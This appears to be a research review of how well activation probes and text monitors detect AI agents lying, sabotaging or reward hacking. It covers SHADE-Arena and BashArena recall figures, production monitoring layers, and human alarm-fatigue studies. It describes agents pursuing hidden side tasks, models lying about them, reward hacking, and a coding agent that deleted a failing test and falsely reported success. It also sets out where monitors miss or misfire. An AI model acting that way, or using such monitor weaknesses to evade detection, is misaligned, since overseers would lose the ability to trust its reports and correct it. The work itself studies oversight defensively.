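The effect of an unusual context does not cancel completely. Suppose that an honest agent's "No" scores −2 and its "Yes" scores +1 at every layer. The contrast is 0.12 − 0.73 = −0.61. If the context adds 4 to both scores, the contrast becomes 0.88 − 0.99 = −0.11. This is still negative, but it is much closer to the positive values expected from a lie and could cross a threshold set on more typical steps.

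### Simulated sabotage

In SHADE-Arena, an agent uses tools to carry out an ordinary main task. In half the runs, it also has instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user did not request. Each agent attempted 14 scenarios, with 25 honest runs and 25 side-task runs per scenario.

An AI judge identified the step where the side task began. Every step from that point on counted as positive, even if the agent had returned to its main task. This labeling fits the follow-up question, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", because answering "No" remains a lie for the rest of the run.

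The steps before that point counted as negative, as did all steps from honest runs. During these earlier steps, the agent already had its secret instructions but had not acted on them. A probe that detected only the instructions would therefore raise false alarms on those steps, so the test partly guards against a shortcut that has affected other deception probes.

The strongest FIBS probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on the longer BashArena tasks. The best language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. In one SHADE-Arena run, the axial probe's score crossed its 1% threshold at the step where the side task began.

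A probe with an AUROC of 0.987 can still miss many sabotage steps. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, its recall would be 79% at a false positive rate of 1% per step, 86% at 2% and 93% at 5%. For an AUROC of 0.980, the same assumption gives a recall of 72% at 1%, close to the 73% that the researchers observed in one BashArena comparison. An operator needs only one alarm to catch a sabotage run, so the share of runs caught could be higher than the share of steps caught, but false alarms also accumulate over honest runs.

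At the 1% rate, the best probe for each of the three largest agents flagged more sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. The lead was largest on Qwen3.5-397B, at 25 to 28 percentage points. No probe design was best for every agent on SHADE-Arena. EFC had the highest recall on four of the five Qwen agents, while the linear ensemble had the highest on Nemotron-3 Ultra. When Kimi K3 was the agent, the text monitor GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more sabotage steps than any probe.

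Some commercial text monitors were at a disadvantage when the false positive rate was limited to 1%. For about 5% of the negative steps, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to give an assessment or its provider blocked the request. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave these steps the highest suspicion score, so no threshold could bring Opus's false positive rate down to 1%. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the maximum score of 100 to between 0.9% and 3.1% of negative steps, so it had no usable threshold at 1% on two of the three largest agents. These results matter to someone choosing a monitor today, but they don't establish that activations contain better evidence than the text.

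The researchers set these thresholds on the same 14 scenarios, so the 1% rate holds by construction. They calculated uncertainty by resampling whole runs, which accounts for errors that cluster within a run. Resampling can't show how the rate would change in a new scenario.

The test is also too small to show that a probe's false positive rate is far below 1%. Each agent had only 350 honest runs. Even if a probe raised no alarms on any of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate per run would be about 0.9%, assuming the runs were independent. Runs of the same scenario probably aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

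### Long tasks and changes of format

BashArena's 628 tasks are more varied. Each agent attempted every task once honestly and once with each of four side tasks, so four fifths of the runs involved sabotage instructions.

The SHADE-Arena question caused false alarms in these long runs, probably because an honest agent does more incidental things over many steps. It might install a missing package or rename a file without an explicit request. If it then says it did only what the user asked for, the answer is arguably false, and a probe that flags it may be working correctly, even though the operator receives an alarm about a harmless action.

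Asking about a hidden side task instead raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on Qwen3.5-397B and by up to 0.12 on Kimi K3, where the linear ensemble gained the most. The axial and EFC probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on Kimi K3 whichever question the researchers asked, which suggests that the larger probes depend less on the wording. On the smallest agent, Qwen3.5-2B, changing the question in SHADE-Arena changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33.

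A deployed agent might misbehave without having a hidden side task, though. It could make an unapproved change to help with the main task, then truthfully deny working on anything else.

The chat template can also affect a probe's performance, because some templates remove the agent's earlier reasoning from the transcript and others keep it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning in the same Nemotron-3 Nano runs, with the same labels, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60. The drop was 0.03 to 0.08 on the larger Nemotron-3 Super and less than 0.02 on Nemotron-3 Ultra. One plausible cause is that the training data contained little reasoning. An operator who changes the template should therefore test the probe again, particularly on a small model.

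Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for monitoring any risky deployment but warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use. Their results support using probes to rank suspicious steps. The error rates come from simulations, though, and could be quite different for an agent working on real software.

### Lies without a sabotage task

The same researchers tested the probes on false statements that ordinary models make without being told to lie. They used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for falsehood. On every model except the smallest, all four probes separated deceptive answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

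The researchers kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. Live traffic also contains evasive and partly true answers, which are harder to classify. Including them would probably lower the AUROC, and it could raise the false positive rate if a probe gave evasive answers similar scores to false ones.

In another test, the researchers selected multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then gave the model a hint, presented as an answer key, and collected cases where it followed a misleading hint. In those cases, they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key. For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models in that family, the axial probe separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly.

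The model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" worked nearly as well on those models. An operator with access to these probabilities could use them without training a probe. However, the best probes did better than this self-report on simulated sabotage.

### When every alarm goes to a reviewer

Another FAR.AI study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), measured the cost of false alarms when someone has to check each one. The study used a linear probe while preparing training data made up of judgments about which of two answers is better. A cheap labeller may prefer a convincing lie, so the probe sends suspicious answers to a more reliable but more expensive labeller.

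The researchers used DolusChat's workplace lies to test probes trained on DolusChat itself or on other datasets. They set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the lies. The last column assumes that one response in 1,000 is deceptive.

| Model | Training data for the probe | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | DolusChat | 0.3% | 23% |
| Llama 70B | MASK | 3.7% | 2.4% |
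| Llama 70B | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 32B | DolusChat | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 32B | Other datasets | 43–67% | 0.1–0.2% |

Poor transfer causes more false alarms here because the researchers held recall fixed. In tests that aim for a 1% false positive rate, a probe that became similarly worse at ranking lies above honest responses would mainly miss more lies. Of 1,000 honest responses from Llama, the expensive labeller would have to check about three with the DolusChat probe, but 140 with the TrueFalseFacts probe. At Qwen's higher false positive rates, it would have to check about half of the honest responses or more, so the probe would save little work.

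Training a probe on answers written by other models had a similar effect. When the researchers applied the probe to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high recall. FIBS probes also learned mostly from other models' text, but they ranked sabotage steps well. Their larger and more varied training data may explain the difference, though the studies also used different models, tasks and kinds of probe.

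The researchers tried a cheaper version that rejects every flagged answer and gives it a negative reward. This version worked about as well as the full method when false positives were rare. But with a probe that flags 67% of honest answers, it would penalise most honest answers during training.

Recall can also be different after training. The researchers set one threshold to catch 99% of the lies in the original data. After training, undetected lies made up 14% of the 405-billion-parameter model's responses, compared with 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model. Even if every response from the larger model had been a lie, recall would have been only 86%, so developers can't assume that error rates measured before training will apply to the finished model.

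DolusChat also favours text monitors. Its conversations always contain enough information to identify the lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect a monitor that reads the text to outperform a probe.

### When misconduct is common

Some forms of agent misconduct are common enough for most alarms to be true. One is reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common agent benchmarks.

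At such rates, even a poor detector has high precision. The table compares a hypothetical probe with a rule that flags every run.

| Detector | Precision if 1% of runs are hacks | If 50% are | If 96% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false positive rate 10% | 8.3% | 90% | 99.5% |
| Flags every run | 1% | 50% | 96% |

A high base rate also makes the false positive rate harder to measure. If 96% of 1,000 runs involve reward hacking, only 40 are honest. Even if a probe raised no alarms on those 40, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate would be about 7%.

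Goodfire found an activation direction that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer manufacturers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in a faint signal.

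These examples are good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure. But both passages only describe cheating, so an agent that reads an article about flawed benchmarks or repairs an exploitable test might set off a false alarm. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the agents' reasoning.

Goodfire suggests pausing a run when a probe detects reward hacking, or using the alarms to find tasks that encourage it. If an alarm pauses the run, a false alarm interrupts honest work. Finding tasks depends less on any single alarm, because a developer can wait until several runs of the same task set off the probe before inspecting it. Even then, the alarms could all be false if wording in the task triggers the probe every time.

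### Probes in deployed systems

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each described a production system that uses activation probes. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* summarises both designs, in which a probe that uses little compute screens traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model. OpenAI described its own layered system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October 2026.

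| Company | Target | What the probe covers | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Misuse for cyberattacks | The user's input, at one middle layer | A language model |
| Anthropic | Misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The input and the response together, across all layers | A language model |
| OpenAI | Misaligned models and unauthorised actions by agents | Internal traffic | A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders |

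*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system. Its probe monitors only inputs, so it can detect a dangerous request but not a lie in the model's answer. According to the paper's summary, known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested.

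*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, the system's probe joins the activations from different layers and updates its score as the text arrives. It takes the response into account, but it looks for dangerous content, which an honest answer could contain and a deceptive one could lack.

Both systems' developers measured performance on misuse, so neither system provides an error rate for detecting deception. Deception also poses a different labelling problem, because a reviewer can usually judge a request for help with an attack from its text, while whether a statement is a lie may depend on what the model believed. The two systems do show that a company can run activation probes at production scale, which supports the claim about cost more than any claim about lie detection.

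Of the three systems, OpenAI's is the most closely related to deception. Activation probes form its lowest layer, which OpenAI calls layer 0. A model-based reviewer comes next, followed by an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human responders can then intervene before an incident gets worse.

OpenAI's listed tests include recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Incidents and simulated attacks can help estimate recall. OpenAI needs ordinary traffic, where nearly all of the work is presumably honest, to estimate how often an alarm is false.

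The earlier figure of about 1,000 moderate alerts among tens of millions of internal coding runs can't be used to calculate a false positive rate for these probes, because it covers alerts from OpenAI's monitoring as a whole. A probe in the lowest layer could flag far more runs than ever reach a person. For example, if it flagged 5% of ten million honest runs, it would send 500,000 of them to the reviewer in the next layer.

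That may be an acceptable rate for a first layer. A false alarm there uses some extra computation, and the reviewer still reads only about one run in 20. A miss is harder to correct, because a run that the probe passes may never reach the later layers. Developers therefore have a reason to accept many more false alarms from a first-layer probe than from a detector that alerts people directly, provided the later checks can distinguish false alarms from real ones.

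Even a probe with a low false positive rate can raise many false alarms when traffic is heavy. Goodfire notes that an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all of these were honest, a probe with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 4.8 million for review. At 0.01% it would still flag about 48,000, a manageable number for a language model but a lot for human reviewers to read.

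## How people respond when most alarms are false

Reviewers who learn that most alarms are false may discount each alarm by about the right amount, discount it too far, or stop looking at alarms altogether. Take a detector that catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, each alarm has about a 0.9% chance of being true. A reviewer who treats that chance as zero, rather than 0.9%, has discounted too far. A reviewer who no longer opens the flagged transcripts can't find out which figure is right.

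The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to true alarms after people have experienced false ones. Laboratory studies generally find that people respond less when alarms are less reliable. The evidence from hospitals, tornado warnings and air traffic control is more mixed.

### Responding to only some of the alarms

Breznitz studied the effect by warning volunteers of a coming shock and observing both their fear and what they did to protect themselves. Breznitz wanted to separate the two reactions because someone who feels less afraid after a false alarm may still take precautions. In one experiment, a series of warnings gave people three minutes to act.

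In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task that required coordination and interrupted it with cockpit-style alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

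Matching sounds reasonable, but it is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. Suppose that a fraction p of alarms are true, that responding to a true alarm brings a benefit B, and that every response costs c. Someone who responds to a random share r of the alarms gains, on average,

gain per alarm = r × (p·B − c)

If the expected benefit of responding to an alarm (p·B) is larger than the cost (c), the gain is highest when people respond to every alarm (r = 1). If it is smaller, the gain is highest when they respond to none (r = 0). For example, if 25 of 100 alarms are true, each true alarm answered has a benefit of 10 and each response has a cost of 1, responding to every alarm gains 150. Responding to a random 25 gains only 37.5 on average, because only about six of them are true. The students who went to extremes may therefore have had the better strategy, provided they chose the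 right extreme for the benefit and cost they faced.

Matching would be far more damaging at the precision expected of deception detectors. In a million responses with 100 deceptive ones, the detector described above raises 10,094 alarms, 95 of them true. A reviewer who matched would open about 95 transcripts and find, on average, one deceptive response. The detector would have 95% recall, but the detector and reviewer together would catch about 1% of the deception. Bliss and colleagues didn't test precision below 25%, so we don't know whether people would match at such low precision. Reviewers can also do better than chance if they can use something in the alarm or the transcript to decide which cases to open first.

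People don't always discount unreliable warnings enough. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, gave students a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production line, with a warning light. For some students the warnings carried no useful information. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to the useless ones throughout the experiment. The useless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information the students were judging.

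Other people make too little use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people judged whether a signal was present with help from an automated aid, which gave a yes-or-no verdict and an estimate of its certainty. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the aid's sensitivity was equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.98, close to the results of the best probes on simulated sabotage. People combined the aid's advice with their own judgment inefficiently, and pairs of people were substantially better at pooling their judgments.

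### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

Meyer's results also suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts, which Meyer called compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while missed events should mainly reduce reliance.

A lower threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses, so it can weaken one kind of trust and strengthen the other. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested this with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, a task meant to resemble flying, while they watched a small display for aircraft on course to come within three miles, with help from an imperfect alert. The table shows how often the alert was right in the two experiments, excluding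 conditions that added a middle level of alert.

| | First experiment | Second experiment, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous aircraft that raised an alert | 36 of 46 | 42 of 46 |
| Harmless aircraft that raised an alert | 10 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Precision | 78% | 72% |

With the lower threshold, pilots complied less with the alerts, but they judged the traffic more accurately and did better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted that fewer misses would let pilots spend less time checking the traffic display, and that a slower response to an alert might be more accurate because the aircraft's path becomes clearer with time. They concluded that misses were harmful enough to justify some extra false alarms.

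This is good evidence that a cry-wolf effect doesn't always worsen overall performance, but it is weak evidence about deception alarms because more than half of the aircraft were dangerous. The extra false alarms lowered precision by only six percentage points, and nearly three quarters of the alerts were still true.

Aids can also be too inaccurate to be worth using. Wickens and Colcombe cite research, including a 2007 paper by Wickens and Dixon, that puts the limit at a reliability of about 75%. Below that, people may keep using an aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

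Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, so the figure can't serve as a minimum for precision. The deception detector in the example is right about 99% of the time, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. The same research also gives the limit as a sensitivity that doesn't depend on the base rate, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83 under the bell-curve assumption. The Apollo probe's median AUROC of 0.75 on models trained to lie is below that, though nobody has shown that the limit holds for people who review transcripts.

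The kind of error a warning system makes may matter as much as how many errors it makes. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watched road scenes and tried to locate hazards. Early warning sounds made them about 400 milliseconds faster, even when only 80% of the warnings were valid. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the sounds didn't help at any level of reliability. The two experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared, so false alarms may not fully explain the different results.

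*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) examines how the precision of a warning affects how quickly people respond. A slow response may not matter much when someone is reviewing transcripts after the event, but it matters when the alarm is supposed to stop an agent that is deleting files.

### Looking for something that is rarely there

A reviewer can open every flagged transcript and still miss the deceptive ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people overlook more targets when targets are rare. Their participants searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

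The detector's precision is the share of alarms that are true, so it determines how often a reviewer sees a real case. At 0.9%, it is close to the 1% in Wolfe and colleagues' rarest condition. If the reviewer also missed 30% of the true cases among the alarms, the detector and reviewer together would catch about 66% of deceptive responses, compared with 95% for the detector alone.

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff thought that people might instead see the target but press the "absent" key out of habit (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 2007). They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothing and food. Half of the adults could press another key to correct their previous answer.

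| Displays that contained a tool | Tools missed, no correction allowed | Tools missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The people in the last column missed 27% of the rarest tools before correcting their answers. They had evidently noticed many of these tools but answered too fast. When people could correct their answers, the remaining differences between the rows were small enough to be due to chance.

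This explanation makes the effect less worrying for careful review. People in the experiment answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study in which the frequency of disease did not significantly affect accuracy. A reviewer who spends several minutes on a transcript is more like the radiologist, though this may not be true of someone who clicks through hundreds of short alarms.

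Much rarer targets may still be a problem. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the searchers were playing a game in which 78 kinds of item were illegal. The players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff suggests that people adjust to how often each kind of target appears and give low priority to those they hardly ever see.

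If the same happens with AI transcripts, a team that regularly finds invented tool results could become good at spotting them and still overlook scheming. A high overall success rate would hide this because invented results would make up most of the confirmed cases.

Most of these experiments differ from a reviewer's situation in the feedback people get. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. In one experiment, 106 people learned after each answer whether they were right, and they missed more targets when targets were less common. In another, 98 people got no feedback. When targets were less common, they didn't reliably miss more, but they reported more targets that weren't there.

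Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing something and become more willing to report a target. In other experiments, people widened a category when examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who never learns the truth might therefore start counting vague or flattering answers as deception, rather than overlooking real cases. However, Cox's targets were not very rare, and the letter T is easier to define than a deceptive answer.

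Planting known targets can reduce misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added planted targets to a similar letter search and told people afterwards whether they had answered correctly. People then found more of the rare real targets. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it was planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked more towards features of the planted letters but didn't inspect more items. Becker and colleagues conclude that the method helps only if the planted targets closely resemble the real ones.

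### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive care units may have the best-known false-alarm problem. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but staff still heard an average of 187 alarms per bed per day.

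Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false, which means precision was about 11%. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for an abnormally slow rhythm.

One patient produced 45% of the 12,671 alarms. This patient's heartbeat signal was weak in most of the electrical leads but clear enough in one for an algorithm to detect. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the patient's monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days. An unusual but honest AI agent could similarly cause repeated false alarms in a deception monitor if its normal activations scored just above the threshold.

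Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. A nurse who ignored all 168 alarms would have been right in 93% of cases but would have missed these 12 episodes, all of which were life-threatening.

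Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after a cardiac arrest at a prestigious medical centre. The patient's monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. US government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which people stop noticing alarms, had contributed to the death. A single case can't show how often this happens, and Drew and colleagues counted alarms rather than nurses' responses to them.

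*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* observed how nurses responded to alarms and found that they responded ineffectively to 61.1% of them. An ineffective response meant silencing, ignoring or switching off the alarm without investigating, or responding late. After the nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the figure was still 53.1%. The study didn't separate true alarms from false ones in these figures, so some of the "ineffective" responses may have been correct guesses that nothing was wrong.

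### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter used data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether casualties were higher in areas with a larger share of false warnings, controlling for other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

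They also estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about equal size. They inferred that the National Weather Service could not save lives just by changing its threshold for issuing warnings, because a lower threshold would catch more tornadoes but also cause more false alarms. Forecasters would have to get better at distinguishing storms that produce tornadoes from those that don't.

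Casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms could differ from others in ways the model didn't capture, although the effect held up when Simmons and Sutter measured false alarms over different areas and periods.

Surveys of behaviour have produced conflicting results. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. A county's actual share of false alarms predicted whether people took protective action, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. This makes a simple cry-wolf explanation less convincing, because people would presumably have to notice the false alarms before they lost trust. People might learn from local habits to respond less to warnings, even if nobody counts the false alarms, or the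 counties might differ in some other way.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the share of false tornado warnings in a respondent's county didn't predict whether they reported taking shelter or other precautions. That share averaged about 87%, but respondents put it at 39%. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also prepare more.

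Their respondents also reported more relief and gratitude, but not more anger, when a warning proved false. When asked how they would react to future warnings, 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen and follow directions, though 44% said it would make them more critical. What people say about themselves may not match what they do in a storm, so the casualty data deserve at least as much weight.

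Missed tornadoes can damage trust too. Lim and colleagues describe a study by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), *False Alarms and Missed Events*, in which false alarms and missed events each lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their stated willingness to respond. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings to avoid false alarms may therefore lose trust by missing more tornadoes.

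### Controllers who ignored the wolf problem

The clearest field evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and left no more of them unanswered, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often.

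The controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were watching the radar themselves, so the alert served mainly as a backup, and a false one was probably easy to recognise. More than half of the alerts were also true, a far higher share than for the arrhythmia alarms or the tornado warnings. The study shows that experts with good independent information can tolerate a moderate share of false alarms, but not how they would respond if nearly all alarms were false.

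Some controllers do face that situation. A 2024 study, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, examined 315 short-term conflict alerts raised over 11 months by a system covering upper airspace in western Africa. Experts classified 313 of them as false, so the precision was 0.6%, slightly below that of the deception detector in the example. But the system raised only about one alert a day, which is a small burden to check even if almost none are true. A nurse with two beds may hear hundreds a day.

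Estimates also depend on what counts as a useless alarm. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en-route facilities were nuisance alerts, based on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. An alert can be correct but still a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the problem.

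### Reviewing alarms about deception

None of the people in these studies were judging whether an AI model had deceived someone, so applying the results to AI developers is an inference. That inference is probably safest where the tasks are most alike. Someone checking whether an agent ran an unauthorised command can look at the transcript, much as a controller looks at the radar, but a reviewer has nothing comparable to look at when only the activations show that a denial is false.

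The nurse scientists in San Francisco could check the other leads or the patient's blood pressure, and they failed to classify only 15 of their 12,671 alarms. An auditor may never establish what a model believed, so reviewers can underestimate how many alarms are true. Suppose that 10% of alarms are true but an investigation can confirm only half of the true ones. After checking 1,000 alarms, a reviewer would have 50 confirmed cases and might conclude that the precision is 5%. If the reviewer then investigated only 5% of alarms to match that estimate, five of the next 100 true alarms would be investigated and two or three would be confirmed. Alarms that nobody investigates provide no feedback, so the mistake could persist.

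How much people rely on a detector also depends on whether they find out about its misses. A pilot or controller may notice a dangerous aircraft on the screen that the system missed. A lie that sets off no alarm may never come to light, so reviewers could go on trusting the detector even if its recall is low. The Apollo probe probably misses more lies than it catches in models trained to lie, so trusting it when it raises no alarm could be a more serious error than discounting its alarms.

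Reviewers may also want an alarm to be false because it can delay a release or create work for colleagues. They can point to plausible innocent explanations, such as that the model was playing a role or didn't believe its statement was false, and some of these will be correct. When precision is 0.9%, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right about 99.1% of them.

A simple calculation shows how incentives could change the decision even if everyone agrees on the probability. Investigating is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is true exceeds the cost of investigating divided by the harm it would prevent. (The costs in the table are invented, and one unit is the cost of reading a transcript.)

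| Who bears the costs | Cost of investigating | Harm from a missed case | Investigate if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society bears all of them | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| The company bears a tenth of the harm | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The company also loses 20 units to a delayed release | 21 | 50 | 42% |

An alarm with a 0.9% chance of being true is worth investigating in the first row but not in the other two. The company in the last row would dismiss it even with a correct estimate of that probability. An outside observer couldn't tell that decision from correct discounting or alarm fatigue, because in all three cases nobody reads the transcript.

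Reviewers may also make the opposite error and judge honest answers to be deceptive. Meyer's students kept responding to useless warnings, especially when the warning was part of what they were looking at. A reviewing tool that highlights suspicious words in a transcript might make an honest answer look deceptive in the same way. Cox's result without feedback suggests that reviewers might widen their idea of deception rather than miss more of it. Which error is more likely may depend on whether the reviewer wants to find misconduct or to release the model.

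The number of alarms matters as well as their precision. Reviewing the 10,094 alarms from a million responses at five minutes each would take one person about 21 weeks of full-time work. Companies therefore use language models to screen alarms first, which can leave people with a manageable number. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or about seven a day. Studies of people can't show how the screening models respond to long runs of false alarms.

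Staff triggered many of those alerts with deliberate tests, which may have helped keep reviewers attentive, as planted targets did for Becker and colleagues' participants. But those targets were letters, and they helped only with similar letters. Tests would prepare reviewers for real scheming only if they resembled it, and OpenAI's monitoring had found no real case to model them on.

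## What error rates and checks would make an alarm credible

The evidence needed to act on an alarm depends on the action. Having a language model reread a transcript takes little effort, so a 1% chance that the alarm is true may be enough. Withdrawing a model from use is disruptive and needs much stronger evidence, which a single alarm can rarely provide.

### The false positive rate that a chosen precision requires

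Solving the precision formula for the false positive rate gives the rate a detector needs in order to reach a chosen precision p:

FPR = TPR·b·(1 − p) / (p·(1 − b))

The table applies this to a detector with 95% recall.

| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 1.9% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.86% | 0.095% | 0.011% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.086% | 0.0095% | 0.001% |

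Raising precision from 10% to 90% means cutting the false positive rate by a factor of 81, whatever the base rate. The figure in the bottom right corner is also very hard to verify. By the rule of three, verifying it would take nearly 300,000 honest answers with no alarms, more than all the responses in Liars' Bench and FIBS combined.

The top row is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. At that base rate, half of a detector's alarms would be true if its false positive rate were 1.9%.

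But Zhang's 2% is a rate per session, so the 1.9% has to be per session too. If a detector scored each of 40 steps in a session and its errors were independent, it could flag only about 0.05% of honest steps to stay within that 1.9%.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. These responses have different costs. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, and L the loss that acting on a true alarm prevents. If an alarm has probability p of being true, acting on it is worthwhile when p·L is greater than (1 − p)·F, or equivalently when

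p > F / (F + L)

The same costs determine the best threshold. The average loss per response is

b·(1 − TPR)·L + (1 − b)·FPR·F

Lowering the threshold a little catches a few more lies and adds a few false alarms. This reduces the average loss as long as the responses at the threshold are more likely to be deceptive than the break-even probability, F/(F + L). The best threshold is therefore the score at which a response has that probability of being deceptive.

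The next table applies this to a detector with an AUROC of 0.987, which the strongest FIBS probes reached on simulated sabotage. It assumes bell curves of equal width and a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The costs are invented, with one unit equal to the cost of reading a transcript.

| Response to an alarm | F | L | Break-even probability | FPR at the best threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
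| A person reads the transcript | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.58% | 73% | 1.3% |
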